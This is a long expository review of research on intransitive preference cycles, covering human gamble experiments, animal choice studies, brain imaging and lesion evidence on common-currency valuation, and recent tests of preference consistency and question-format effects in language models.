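Cycles like those of Tversky's participants could arise because people ignore small differences or because they weigh all differences on a curved scale. To compare these explanations directly, Ranyard, Montgomery and Luckman (2024) developed a simplified additive-difference model and a threshold model in *Violations of transitive preference*. Both models allow for random variation in choices.

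The models differ on whether a large enough prize can make up for worse odds. Tversky's two extreme gambles were a 7/24 chance of $5 and an 11/24 chance of $4. A participant who chooses the second because its odds are clearly better might be trading odds off against prize. If so, raising the $5 to $10 or $20 should change the choice at some point. Under a strict threshold rule that puts odds first, no prize would be large enough, because the difference in odds alone decides the choice.

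Across six replications of Tversky's task, the simplified additive-difference model fits most individuals' choices well, including many that violate weak stochastic transitivity. It can also describe people who choose transitively, since only some parameter values produce cycles. Many transitive participants chose as if they looked only at the prize or only at the odds. However, a good fit doesn't establish that a person's preferences are cyclic, because someone whose ranking shifts can also violate weak stochastic transitivity.

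*Testing transitivity of preferences using linked designs* tests the threshold rule more strictly. It uses the same prizes and odds in several sets of gambles, so a threshold estimated from a person's cycle in one set predicts where that person's choices should cycle in another. Of 136 people, one violated transitivity in two sets in a way that a single threshold rule could explain.

Even that person failed a further test, as did most of the others. Suppose one gamble pays $95 or $5 and another pays $55 or $20, and both offer the same chance of the better prize. Someone who follows a threshold rule ignores whatever two options have in common, so raising that chance from 5 to 95 percent shouldn't change their choice. But it gives anyone who combines prizes with odds a good reason to switch to the first gamble. Most participants' choices depended on such shared features. This is strong evidence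 that people seldom follow the threshold rule consistently, and it doesn't depend on cycles being rare.

### Cycles without close calls

People usually decide faster, and make fewer mistakes, when one option is clearly better. If noise caused the cycles, at least one choice in each cycle should tend to be slow. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) uses this idea in a test that combines choices with response times.

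On each trial, their chooser perceives a momentary lead of x over y, made up of a true lead and noise that averages zero. The chooser takes x if the momentary lead is positive and y if it is negative, and decides faster the larger the lead is in either direction. Let p(x, y) be the probability of choosing x, and F(x, y)(t) the share of those choices made within time *t*. The data reveal a preference for x if, for every *t*,

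p(x, y) · F(x, y)(t) ≥ p(y, x) · F(y, x)(t)

and a strict preference if the left side is larger for some *t*. In other words, whatever deadline we set, the chooser has taken x at least as often as y by then. Because fast choices mean large leads, large leads for x must be at least as common as equally large leads for y. The average lead therefore can't favour y, and since the noise averages zero, neither can the true lead.

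This test can identify a chooser who merely switches between rankings. Suppose someone judges the three flats by one criterion at a time, using each equally often. A beats B by 12 points on space and by 10 on quiet, but B beats A by 20 on light. A wins two thirds of the trials, but the fastest third go to B, so the test does not reveal a preference for A. The same happens with the other two pairs. In general, the leads around a cycle add up to zero under any one set of scores. The average leads must therefore also add up to zero, so they can't all favour the cycle.

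Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the test to two earlier experiments with lotteries that differed only in prize and probability. Davis-Stober and colleagues (2015) asked 60 people to choose between the lotteries in 20 pairs, 48 times per pair. Kalenscher and colleagues (2010) asked 30 people in a brain scanner to do the same for ten pairs, 20 times per pair.

| | Davis-Stober and colleagues | Kalenscher and colleagues |
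|---|---|---|
| Possible cycles in which the test settled every pair | 20.8% | 54.3% |
| Share of those that were actual preference cycles | 19.2% | 13.8% |
| Range across participants | 2% to 40% | 0% to 50% |

These figures are averages over participants, and they imply that the test found cycles in roughly 4 percent of the places where they could occur in the first experiment and 6 to 8 percent in the second. Time limits don't seem to cause the cycles, since the rates in the 2015 experiment did not differ significantly between sessions with and without a four-second limit.

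The data are too few to support Alós-Ferrer and colleagues' conclusion that no model of transitive preferences with noise can explain these cycles. In one of their examples, a participant in the scanner made the three choices in a cycle 65, 90 and 60 percent of the time. Sixty percent is 12 choices out of 20, and someone choosing by coin toss would reach at least 12 about one time in four. The theorem concerns exact probabilities and response-time distributions, which 20 choices can only estimate.

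The test also works only if people decide faster when their preference is stronger, and so choose faster between their best and worst options than between neighbouring ones. This is plausible for most choices, but someone applying a simple rule might decide equally fast on every pair. If a chooser drew one of Condorcet's three rankings for each trial and applied it at the same speed to every pair, the test would report a cycle even though every choice followed a ranking.

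The pattern of these cycles is still informative. The most common ones begin with people repeatedly giving up a little money for slightly better odds, and end with them giving up a lot of probability for a much larger prize. Tversky's participants did the reverse. A threshold rule could explain the newer cycles if people compared prizes first and ignored small differences between them. A majority vote between prize and odds could not explain them, because the two criteria would tie on every pair.

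### Bees, jays and flies

In *Intransitivity of preferences in honey bees* (1994), Sharoni Shafir reported violations of transitivity in honeybees' choices between artificial flowers that differed in depth and amount of nectar. He took this as support for the view that bees compare flowers instead of giving each a fixed value. In *Intransitive preferences in hoarding gray jays* (2001), Thomas Waite offered wild birds a choice between a raisin a short way into a tube and more raisins further in. The jays took the smaller, nearer reward when the two were one step apart but, as with Tversky's gambles, this preference did not extend to the choice between the nearest and furthest rewards.

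In their 2011 review, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober concluded that unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences was lacking in both animals and people. In a 2021 guide, Regenwetter and other colleagues explained why many claims of intransitive preferences in animals fail statistically.

Pooling choices across birds can easily mislead. Suppose 20 birds each make 20 choices on every pair, and together they take A over B, B over C and C over A 60 percent of the time. With 400 choices per pair, each majority would be highly significant if the choices were independent. But the cycle sum is only 1.8, so every bird could have an ordinary ranking that differs from other birds' rankings. Testing each bird separately doesn't fully solve the problem, because hunger can change a single bird's ranking from one day to the next.

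In *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive*, Devin Arbuthnott and colleagues (2017) found the opposite. When males chose between females from different inbred lines, their choices put the lines in a single order from most to least preferred. The males that chose this way also had more offspring. The order largely held when the researchers impaired either the males' sight or their chemical senses, but not when they impaired both. The flies therefore seem to have had two sources of information that mostly agreed, and criteria that agree don't produce cycles however the animal combines them. Since the order comes from many males' choices, some individual males could still have had different rankings or none.

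### How many people have stable cycles

The human experiments set different standards for a stable cycle, so it would be wrong to add their results together:

| Experiment | People | Options | People with recurring cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birnbaum and Gutierrez | 744 | Tversky's gambles | 12 gave the same cycle twice |
| *Testing transitivity of preferences using linked designs* | 136 | Linked sets of gambles | 1 in two sets |
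| Regenwetter and colleagues | 18 | Gambles like Tversky's | 1 beyond any mixture of rankings |
| Birnbaum | 22 | Gambles with a circle of likelier winners | 7 at least part of the time |
| Later group of undergraduates | 220 | The same gambles | 3 in more than 5 of 16 passes |
| Tsetsos and colleagues | 21 | Job candidates shown as bars | 3 beyond any mixture of rankings |

A reasonable estimate for ordinary gambles is that between one person in a hundred and one in twenty has a stable cycle. In Tsetsos and colleagues' experiment with evenly matched candidates, the rate was about one in seven. Birnbaum found cycles in seven of 22 people, but he used gambles chosen because they had produced cycles before, and he counted people whose cycles came and went. The rate clearly depends on the task, as the effect of the display in *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences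 in multiattribute choice* also suggests.

A single ranking with some errors is enough to explain how most people choose between gambles. The few people with stable cycles don't all have the same one. Majority rule fits one of Birnbaum's 22 participants and about 1 percent of the undergraduates' preference patterns, and regret theory has failed the tests designed for it. Additive-difference models have held up best because they allow each person a different curve, which can produce a cycle in either direction. That flexibility also makes them hard to refute, unless an experimenter estimates a person's curve from one set of options and uses it to predict that person's cycles in another.

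## Whether the brain values options whole or attribute by attribute

According to the common-currency hypothesis, the brain gives each option one overall value on a single scale and then compares those values. The brain could instead compare the options one attribute at a time, size with size and price with price, and then combine the results.

The brain can use any number of criteria whether it values options whole or compares them attribute by attribute. Both methods lead to the same choices if the brain just adds up the differences between the options' attributes, as in a weighted sum. If it transforms each difference before adding, only attribute-by-attribute comparison can produce a stable preference cycle.

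If the brain values each option whole, in a common currency, inconsistency comes from noise and is most common when values are nearly equal. Suppose the brain judges the difference in value between two options with a random error that has a standard deviation of 10 points. If three options are worth 62, 60 and 58 points, choosing once from each pair produces a cycle 23 percent of the time, almost as often as choosing by coin toss, and the two directions are about equally common. If the options are 20 points apart, a cycle appears about once in 1,800 passes through the three pairs. If the brain instead compares options attribute by attribute, a cycle can recur in the same direction, and the choice that completes it can be between the two options that differ most, as it was with Tversky's gambles.

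### Evidence for a single scale

The best-known evidence for a common currency comes from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded single neurons there while monkeys chose between two juices in varying amounts. The monkeys' choices showed how much of one juice they valued as highly as a given amount of the other. Some neurons fired in proportion to the value of one of the juices on offer. The firing of others varied with the value of the chosen juice, and a third group signalled only which juice the monkey had chosen.

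Padoa-Schioppa and Assad then changed the pairings and found neurons that responded to a juice the same way whatever the alternative. They called these responses menu-invariant. In Harvard's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex and neuroeconomics* (2007), Padoa-Schioppa explains that menu-invariant values lead to transitive preferences, and suggests these neurons could be responsible for transitivity.

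The logic is sound if the neurons' signals determine the choice, but choices between juices are a poor test for cycles. *Absence of Spatial Tuning in the Orbitofrontal Cortex* describes a typical day in another experiment, when a monkey chose berry over orange every time, orange over grape 85 percent of the time, and berry over grape every time. These choices follow a ranking with a few errors. Recordings from animals like this show that stable values can accompany transitive choices, but not what the same neurons would do if the animal chose in a cycle.

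In people, most of the evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity. Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher reviewed such studies in 2012 and argued that activity in one part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobe, varies with the value of very different rewards, such as food and money. Glimcher (2022), in *Efficiently irrational*, adds that three meta-analyses, covering hundreds of studies in total, all point to a single representation of value.

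*Single-Dimensional Human Brain Signals for Two-Dimensional Economic Choice Options* reports a more demanding test. The experimenters offered people bundles of two milkshakes and worked out from their choices which bundles they liked equally. Activity in the ventral striatum, midbrain and orbitofrontal cortex changed when a bundle's value changed, but not when its composition changed and its value stayed the same, as expected if the brain uses a common currency. However, when people bid for the bundles instead of choosing between them, the activity appeared in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and dorsal striatum instead, so where the brain represents the currency may depend on the task.

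Glimcher also describes a debate over whether the brain computes a single value or has two competing evaluators. People discount rewards steeply over short delays and less steeply over long ones, so someone might take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. One explanation was that the brain has an impulsive module, which values only immediate rewards, and a patient one, which values both immediate and delayed rewards. An early fMRI study seemed to find the impulsive module, because the ventral striatum and ventromedial prefrontal cortex responded to the value of immediate rewards but not delayed ones.

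The delayed rewards might have been worth too little for the scanner to detect a response. When later researchers offered much larger delayed rewards, the same two areas responded to them too. The signal also matched how each person discounted delayed rewards, steeply at first and then more slowly. Glimcher concludes that people's inconsistency doesn't come from conflict between an emotional self and a rational one.

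The experiment is strong evidence against an impulsive module in those two areas. It is much weaker evidence against several criteria, because we would expect to find a total after the brain has combined them. Glimcher's opponents also imagined modules that take turns controlling behaviour, which is closer to a mixture of rankings than to a vote.

### Inconsistency as the price of cheap coding

Glimcher argues that the brain can have a single value for each option and still choose inconsistently, because precision uses energy. A person eats about 2,000 kilocalories a day, and the brain uses about 400 of them. If ten times the precision required ten times the energy, the person would have to eat nearly three times as much. Natural selection might therefore favour a brain that sometimes picks the second-best option.

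Such a brain should use its limited precision where it helps most. In Glimcher's example, a neuron devotes most of its range of firing rates to the rewards it meets most often. When it fires at half its maximum rate, the reward must be worth between 13 and 17 units. If its firing instead rose evenly over all possible rewards, the same rate could indicate a reward of anywhere from 20 to 43 units. The efficient neuron encodes common rewards more precisely than rare ones, so errors should be more frequent among options of an unfamiliar size, and not only between near ties.

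In one experiment that Glimcher cites, hungry people bid for 30 snacks, then spent 300 trials bidding only on the snacks they valued least or, in another condition, most. After the low-value snacks, their bids for the full set rose by about 10 percent and then gradually returned to normal. Glimcher counts this change in what people would pay for the same snack as intransitive behaviour, but someone whose bids all rose by a tenth would still rank the snacks in the same order.

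The mechanism he proposes is divisive normalisation, in which neurons scale their response to each option by what else is on offer. For two options with inputs x₁ and x₂, the response to the first is

x₁^α / (M + ω₁x₁^α + ω₂x₂^α)

M reflects the rewards the chooser has come to expect, α controls how steeply the response rises, and the weights ω set how much each current option counts. The response to the second option has x₂^α as its numerator and the same denominator as the first. The option with the larger input therefore gets the larger response, whatever the other values are. Noise can still cause errors, but the rule can't produce a stable cycle.

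Glimcher accepts that the basic model can't explain clear reversals of preference, and says that models with two successive stages, or with separate coding of attributes, can. The three flats show how much the second change matters. Let M be 0, α be 2 and both weights be 1. The brain can apply the formula to the flats' total scores, or to each criterion separately before adding up the responses:

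| Comparison | Lead when the brain normalises totals | Lead when it normalises each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| A minus B | +0.03 | +0.24 |
| B minus C | +0.02 | +0.20 |
| C minus A | −0.05 | +0.13 |

The brain ranks the flats A, B, C if it applies the formula to their totals, but the same formula produces Condorcet's cycle if the brain applies it to each criterion separately. Efficient coding is therefore compatible with both hypotheses. It explains a stable cycle here only because the response to each criterion depends on the rival flat before the brain computes any total.

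### Evidence for comparing attributes

Ivo Vlaev and colleagues asked in a 2011 review whether the brain calculates value at all. They placed theories of choice on a spectrum. At one end, the brain values each option and takes the better one. In the middle, it calculates values, but the choice depends heavily on the other options available. At the far end, it only makes comparisons and may never calculate a value. They argued that behavioural evidence had been moving researchers away from the first position.

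Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv went further in 2021, arguing that the brain may not normally represent economic value anywhere. Many neurons respond more strongly to better rewards, but this doesn't prove that they encode value or that the brain uses the signal to choose. For example, better rewards also attract more attention, so a neuron whose activity rises with attention would seem to encode value. Hayden and Niv suggest that animals may learn directly which action to take in a given situation. Their argument weakens the case for a common currency, but it isn't evidence that attributes compete, because an animal that had learned what to do wouldn't need that competition either.

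A third position is that the brain values options both whole and attribute by attribute. *Multiattribute Decision-making in Macaques Relies on Direct Attribute Comparisons* outlines a distributed theory in which no single area makes the decision. In one version, the options compete by suppressing each other, on each attribute and also as wholes, and both contests feed into a final competition. The paper's own evidence comes from the choices of rhesus macaques, which suggest that the monkeys compared attributes directly but can't show where in the brain this happened.

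A brain wired for competition between attributes does not necessarily choose in cycles. *Excitatory-inhibitory tone shapes decision strategies in a hierarchical neural network model* describes a simulated network that receives two attributes of each of two options, processes them in an intermediate layer and chooses the option whose final signal first reaches 35 spikes per second. The balance between excitation and inhibition in the intermediate layer determines which strategy the network follows, so predicting its choices requires knowing that balance as well as the connections.

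### Scanning people who choose in cycles

In *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, Kalenscher, Tobler and colleagues (2010) looked for the two kinds of valuation in people whose choices were circular. They scanned 31 people and excluded four who had moved their heads too much. The participants chose between five gambles modelled on Tversky's, ranging from a 29 percent chance of $500 in play money to a 41 percent chance of $400. From each gamble to the next, the prize fell by $25 and the chance of winning rose by three percentage points.

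One participant chose A over B every time, B over C 80 percent of the time, and C over A 95 percent of the time. These rates sum to 2.75, which is too high even for a mixture of rankings with errors, though each rate comes from only 20 choices. Noise around a stable set of values explains this person's choices very poorly.

Kalenscher and colleagues classified 17 of the 27 participants as intransitive and analysed their scans. They measured a gamble's desirability relative to a particular alternative as the log odds of choosing it. If someone chooses B over C 80 percent of the time, for example, B's desirability relative to C is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. Activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the posterior parietal cortex and the putamen rose with the desirability of the chosen gamble. When two of three gambles were paired, choosing the first produced more activity in these areas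 than choosing the second, and choosing the second produced more than choosing the third, but choosing the first produced less than choosing the third. They concluded that the brain's value signals were intransitive.

This conclusion is weaker than it sounds because the researchers picked the areas whose activity followed a measure calculated from the participants' choices. Those choices formed a cycle, so the activity had to form one too, as the researchers acknowledge. An area that responded to how easy a choice felt could also have passed the test, because people make one-sided choices more easily. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex fell as desirability rose, the opposite of what most studies of value report. The analysis also used a lenient statistical threshold that did not correct for the number of brain locations searched.

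A second finding comes closer to showing separate criteria. Kalenscher and colleagues estimated how much weight each participant gave to differences in prize and in odds at each distance between the gambles. Activity in the right posterior insula was highest when prizes had priority, and activity in the posterior cingulate cortex was highest when odds did. Activity in neither area distinguished large from small differences in control trials where the gambles differed in only one respect, so the areas probably weren't just responding to the numbers on the screen.

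The two analyses used the same quantity, the weight on prizes minus the weight on odds, with opposite signs. Two areas whose activity moves in opposite directions along one scale don't establish that the brain has separate evaluators for money and safety. The results were also nearly identical when the researchers replaced their curved weighting functions with straight lines, so the scans provide little support for the particular curves that would explain the cycles.

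Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) questioned who belonged in the analysis. In a commentary on the study, they re-examined choices from 30 participants, 18 of whom the original index would call intransitive. For each person, they asked how much better a given model explained the choices than a model with no restrictions at all:

| Best explanation | All 30 people | The 18 with a high index |
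|---|---|---|
| A mixture of rankings, or one ranking with errors | 14 | 3 |
| A model that allows intransitive preferences | 7 | 6 |
| Undecided | 9 | 9 |

Only a third of the supposedly intransitive group clearly belonged there. The averaged scans therefore combine a few people who may have had real cycles with others who may have been switching between rankings. Brown and colleagues recommend analysing only people whose choices clearly fit one model, and looking for a difference in the brain between changing one's ranking and making errors. Finding one would help settle the dispute over noise, because choice rates alone often fit both explanations.

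### Damage to the ventromedial frontal lobe

Studying people with brain damage can reveal which regions a choice requires, whereas scans show only where activity accompanies it. If the ventromedial frontal lobe held the brain's only common currency, people who had lost that region should find it hard to choose consistently. *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior* notes that patients with damage there violated transitivity more often than other people. In a 2011 test by Camille and colleagues, such patients also more often violated a related condition for choices within a budget. A person violates this condition by, for example, buying one basket of goods when a second is affordable, and later buying the second when the first costs less.

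Yu, Dana and Kable tested whether people with ventromedial frontal damage have cyclic preferences or merely unstable ones in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* (2022). Patients and healthy people chose between two artworks, two brands of chocolate or two gambles at a time. They saw ten pairs in each category 15 times, so that the researchers could test whether a mixture of rankings could explain their choices. They also chose once between each pair from a larger set of 10 or 11 options, and the researchers counted the choices that contradicted each participant's overall ranking.

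| Group | People | Choices against own ranking | Significant violations of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventromedial frontal damage | 13 | 9.9% | 0 of 39 tests |
| Other frontal damage | 10 | 9.1% | 1 of 30 tests |
| No damage | 20 | 5.7% | 5 of 60 tests |

(The percentages count single choices, so they aren't comparable with the 25 percent of triples that coin tosses would turn into cycles.)

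The patients were less consistent than healthy people, but none significantly violated the mixture. Yu and colleagues fitted a drift diffusion model, in which noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold for one option. The groups differed only in the amount of noise, which averaged 0.12 for the patients with ventromedial damage, 0.09 for healthy people and 0.07 for the other patients. Among the patients with ventromedial damage, those with more noise made more choices against their own ranking. Yu and colleagues concluded that this part of the brain keeps preferences stable but isn't necessary for transitivity.

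The evidence for noisier preferences is better than the evidence that every patient's preferences were transitive. Only about 5 percent of all possible sets of choice probabilities would pass the test, so passing it is some evidence of transitivity. But frequent errors can make a fixed cycle look like a mixture of rankings, so the test was least able to detect cycles in the people whose choices were noisiest.

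More surprisingly, four of the 20 healthy participants violated the mixture on gambles, when a 5 percent false-alarm rate would produce about one. Four or more would occur by chance less than 2 percent of the time. Clear signs of cycles therefore appeared mainly in people with intact brains, and mainly with options that set one attribute directly against another. Damage to a value signal would not easily explain this pattern, which fits the idea that healthy people sometimes compare prizes and odds separately. However, fifteen answers per pair are few for this kind of test.

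The damage also does not always make choices less consistent, and *Economic and social values in the brain*, a review of such lesions, describes the effect as small when it occurs. The review notes that patients can still make decisions readily. Yu and colleagues think other regions may compensate, which would be difficult if the whole common currency were in one place.

In 2019, Pelletier and Fellows found a more specific difficulty in patients with ventromedial frontal damage. After being taught the values of unfamiliar objects, the patients had trouble choosing when an object's value depended on the combination of its attributes, but not when each attribute added its own share. For example, a red handle might be good on a square object and bad on a round one, while a blue handle is the reverse. Neither colour nor shape then has a value by itself, so nobody could choose correctly by comparing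 colour with colour and shape with shape. Healthy people can learn such values, so the brain must be able to evaluate some options as wholes. The patients' success with the other objects suggests that it has another method when the attributes can be judged separately.

### What a vote in the brain would look like

The brain probably values options both whole and attribute by attribute, in proportions that depend on the task. When it compares attributes one at a time, it could add up the differences or just count how many attributes favor each option. If it only counts, the size of each difference must be lost somewhere between the signals for single attributes and the choice. Flat A leads flat C by 22 points on space and trails by 10 on light and 9 on quiet. If A's lead on space shrank to 15, a chooser who added up the differences would switch from A to C, whereas one who counted attributes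 would choose C in both cases. Brain recordings could show whether the signal that drives the choice also stays the same when the lead shrinks, and at what stage the size of the lead is lost.

A graded signal for space would not rule out a vote, because a later stage might keep only the signal's direction. A signal for the winning flat would not be enough to establish a vote either, because a weighted sum, a threshold rule and regret all end with some activity that favours the chosen option. The brain images in Kalenscher and colleagues' study consisted of cubes three millimetres wide, each of which holds hundreds of thousands of neurons. Separate groups of neurons for separate attributes could therefore sit side by side in one cube and look like a single value.

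The choice of options matters as much as the resolution. With Kalenscher and colleagues' gambles, as with Tversky's, a vote between prize and odds would have tied on every trial, so voting can't explain the participants' cycles. To test whether the brain takes such a vote, experimenters would need options with at least three attributes and people who reliably choose among them in a cycle.

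## How often language models choose in cycles, and how much the questioning explains

Language models are convenient subjects for experiments on preference cycles because they can answer the same question thousands of times without tiring or remembering earlier answers. But their answers can also depend on how a question is laid out, and some layouts produce cycles by themselves.

### Fewer cycles in more capable models

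Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) report in *Utility Engineering* that more capable models make choices with fewer cycles. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes drawn from 500 short descriptions, which ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. Each model had to reply with just "A" or "B", and answered each pair it was shown 20 times, ten in each order. The researchers drew triples of outcomes at random and calculated how often the preferences formed a cycle. The rate fell steeply as models' scores rose on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, and was below 1 percent for the largest models.

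GPT-4o did a little worse than that. Mazeika and colleagues give the logarithm of its cycle rate as −1.61, against −0.484 for a simulated model that answers at random. If these logarithms are to base ten, as in their graph, the rates are about 2.5 and 33 percent. The second figure is puzzlingly high, because coin tosses should produce cycles in only 25 percent of triples. Ties may be the reason, since 20 coin tosses come out ten to ten about 18 percent of the time. The appendix they cite for the calculation lists the study's limitations and doesn't explain the difference.

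Random triples are also a lenient test. Suppose a model ranks the 500 outcomes firmly but chooses at random between any two within 25 places of each other. It would choose at random for about one pair in ten, yet only about 0.4 percent of random triples would be cycles, because most triples from such a varied list are easy to rank. The low rates therefore show that the largest models have a broad ranking, but they are weak evidence about choices between similar outcomes, where conflicting criteria would matter most.

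If a model chose by a vote among three criteria with unrelated rankings, 5.6 percent of triples would be cycles, well above the rate for the largest models. The low rate is evidence against that kind of vote, but a vote among criteria that mostly agree could still produce few cycles. The decline in cycles as models become more capable is even weaker evidence about the number of criteria. Weaker models often gave different answers when the order of the options changed, and a model that stops answering erratically will produce fewer cycles however many criteria it uses.

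### Gambles and the effect of fine-tuning

Song and colleagues tested closer choices, using Tversky's gambles and others like them. Their ten models were versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, which date from 2023 and 2024 and are far behind current systems. Half were base models, which continue a text, and half were chat or instruct versions, which Meta had trained further (fine-tuned) to respond to users. Each model chose between every pair of gambles in five sets of five. Each pair appeared in both orders and in six number formats, with ten repetitions of each combination, so the ten models made 60,000 choices in total.

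The 600 tests compared each combination of language model, set and format against both weak stochastic transitivity and a mixture of rankings. A test counted as a violation when the answers were more than 3.16 times as probable under an unrestricted statistical model as under the transitive one. Of the 11 violations, ten were of the mixture and one was of weak stochastic transitivity. All 11 came from chat or instruct versions, and seven came from a single language model, the smaller Llama 3 Instruct.

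The evidence that fine-tuning generally makes models less transitive is thin, because most of the violations came from one model. The base models may also have passed the transitivity test because they had no preferences. Coin tosses fit a mixture of rankings perfectly, so a model that answered almost at random, or always picked "Gamble 1", would pass. Song and colleagues can't rule this out from the results they report, which show which account of the choices fitted best but not how often each model chose each gamble. To explain the difference, they guess that fine-tuned models vary their answers more to suit the user's input. *Utility Engineering* doesn't add evidence on the effect of fine-tuning, because its main experiments used only chat models.

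Birnbaum's objection about independence also applies here. The experimenters reset the random-number generator to the same ten seeds for every question (one seed appears twice in their list), so a model's answers to different questions shared the same random draws.

### Models as judges

Developers often use language models to judge other models' answers. If a judge's preferences form a cycle, there may be no best answer for it to pick. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) asked three now-old models which of two long answers to a question people would prefer. They asked about each pair three times and took the majority answer. GPT-4o violated transitivity in 4.7 percent of cases, Llama-4-Scout in 12.2 percent and Gemini-2.5-flash in 15.3 percent.

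These rates look much worse than those in *Utility Engineering*, but the chance baseline is probably different. Jahan and colleagues class a triple as "not testable" if the first two choices already rule out a cycle, which happens when the judge prefers B to both A and C or prefers both of them to B. Of the eight possible patterns of three choices, four are testable and two of those are cycles, so a judge choosing at random would violate transitivity in 50 percent of testable triples.

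If the published rates leave out the untestable triples, they overstate how common cycles are. Every cycle is testable, but a ranking is testable only when B is in the middle, which happens about a third of the time. Corrected for this, the three rates would be about 1.6, 4.4 and 5.7 percent of all triples. Jahan and colleagues don't report how many triples they tested alongside these rates, so the gap between Llama and Gemini could be due to chance.

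| Study | Options | Answers per pair | What counts as a violation | Result | What coin tosses would give |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | 500 varied outcomes | 20 | A cycle in a random triple | About 2.5% for GPT-4o, under 1% for the largest models | About 33% in their simulation |
| Song and colleagues | Sets of five similar gambles | 20 | Answers that fit a transitive model poorly | 11 of 600 tests | Close to none for the mixture test |
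| Jahan and colleagues | Long answers to the same question | 3 | A cycle, apparently among testable triples | 4.7% to 15.3% | 50% of testable triples |

The three results can't be compared directly because the first and third are shares of triples, while the second is a share of statistical tests, each covering ten pairs. How close the options are also varies across the results, and this affects the number of cycles as much as the choice of model does.

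### How a question can create a cycle

Suppose a model always picks whichever option comes first. If an experimenter asks "A or B?", "B or C?" and "C or A?", the model will choose in a cycle, however often the experimenter repeats the questions. If the last question is "A or C?" instead, the same habit produces a ranking. The experimenter can correct for this by asking every question equally often in both orders, so that the model picks each option in a pair half the time.

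Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders, and found that when GPT-4o had no clear preference it often favoured the answer "A", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". They think this is how models express indifference when the question doesn't allow it. As evidence, they show that a single score per outcome fits the choices better after averaging over both orders. But averaging would improve the fit whatever caused the habit, and if the habit overrode a slight preference, averaging could make that preference look like indifference. Letting the model answer "equally good" would test their explanation more directly.

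The order of the answers may also have contributed to the judges' cycles. Swapping the two answers lowered the accuracy of Gemini and Llama-4 by nearly two percentage points but hardly affected GPT-4o, which also had the fewest cycles. With only three models, this pattern could be a coincidence.

A preference for a label is easy to confuse with a preference for a position, because the first option is usually also "Option A". Swapping the options cancels both effects. To tell them apart, an experimenter can swap the letters and leave the options in place. A label that always stays with the same option acts like a fixed bonus. If a model uses a single score, this bonus can change its ranking but can't produce a cycle. Labels create cycles in such a model only when they move between options from one question to the next.

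Differences in wording can also produce cycles. One phrasing might lead the model to consider price and another comfort, and the rankings might differ. If the experimenter uses one phrasing for two pairs and the other for the third pair, the answers can form a cycle that neither phrasing would produce alone. It is safer to use one wording for every pair, describe each option identically every time, and then repeat the whole set in another wording.

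Mazeika and colleagues varied the wording, labels, punctuation and language of their questions for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and the fitted scores stayed highly correlated. This is good evidence that the broad ranking is stable. However, the outcomes varied so much that the correlation would barely change if many neighbours in the ranking swapped places.

Their questions also don't specify what the model should assume about the world. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that a model that believes cancer has already been cured may place little value on the statement that it has been. They raise this as a problem for comparing models, but it could affect a single model too. If the other option in a pair changes what the model assumes about the world, the same statement describes different outcomes in different pairs. Stating the background in every question would prevent this.

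The format of numbers affects models' choices even when the options are mathematically identical. Eight of the 11 violations that Song and colleagues found occurred when they gave the odds as percentages, and six of those eight also had a dollar sign before the prize. Format can change which differences a model detects. One of their example questions uses chances of 7/24 and 1/3, which are harder to compare at a glance than 7/24 and 8/24. A model that missed such small differences could choose in the same cycle as Tversky's participants. Analysing each format separately, as Song and colleagues did, shows whether a cycle persists when the format changes. If it doesn't, the model may be using a threshold that depends on how it reads numbers.

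Even with all of these things controlled, a model choosing between near-equal options will produce some cycles by chance. Repeating the questions more times won't help if the experimenter records only the more frequent answer, because a split of 11 to 9 then counts as a preference. Experimenters can allow ties, or record a preference only when the split is too uneven to be luck.

The temperature setting, which controls how much randomness enters a model's output, can make this problem worse. Suppose a model assigns a 51 percent probability to each of three choices: A over B, B over C, and C over A. At a temperature of one, it answers with those probabilities, and its cycle sum is 1.53. At zero, it always gives the more likely answer, so its cycle sum is 3 and its near-indifference looks like a firm cycle. Jahan and colleagues used a temperature of zero, so their three repetitions would seldom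 reveal a close call. Sampling at a temperature of one avoids this, as does reading the probabilities directly where the developer makes them available.

Pooling answers across prompts can also create a cycle if the model has a different ranking under each prompt, just as pooling the adviser's choices over three days did. It can hide cycles too, because opposite cycles under two prompts average out to 50 percent on every pair. Experimenters can avoid both errors by checking for cycles within each prompt before combining the answers.

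### Dollar values that don't add up

Newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, have failed a stricter test of consistency. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of a user's preferences and asked them to name dollar amounts for that user. Some questions asked for the most the user would pay for a flight, an apartment or a hotel room. Others gave two priced offers and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the offers equally attractive. Each model answered 300 questions 15 times.

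If a model gave each item a single dollar value, the two kinds of question would agree on average. Five of the six models failed this test in all nine groups of questions, and the sixth, Qwen 3.6 27B, failed it in four. Even with the best-fitting values, the typical error was 1.6 to 6.1 percent of the price for flights and apartments, and 19 to 45 percent for hotels.

A model can fail this test without ever choosing in a cycle. Suppose it values flat A at $100 more than B, and B at $100 more than C, but A at only $120 more than C. Its choices follow the ranking A, B, C, but if each flat had one dollar value, A would be worth $200 more than C. Transitivity depends only on which option the model prefers, while this test also depends on the size of the preference. A model that does choose in a cycle always fails the test, because the three differences around the cycle are all positive, and they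 would add up to zero if each flat had one value.

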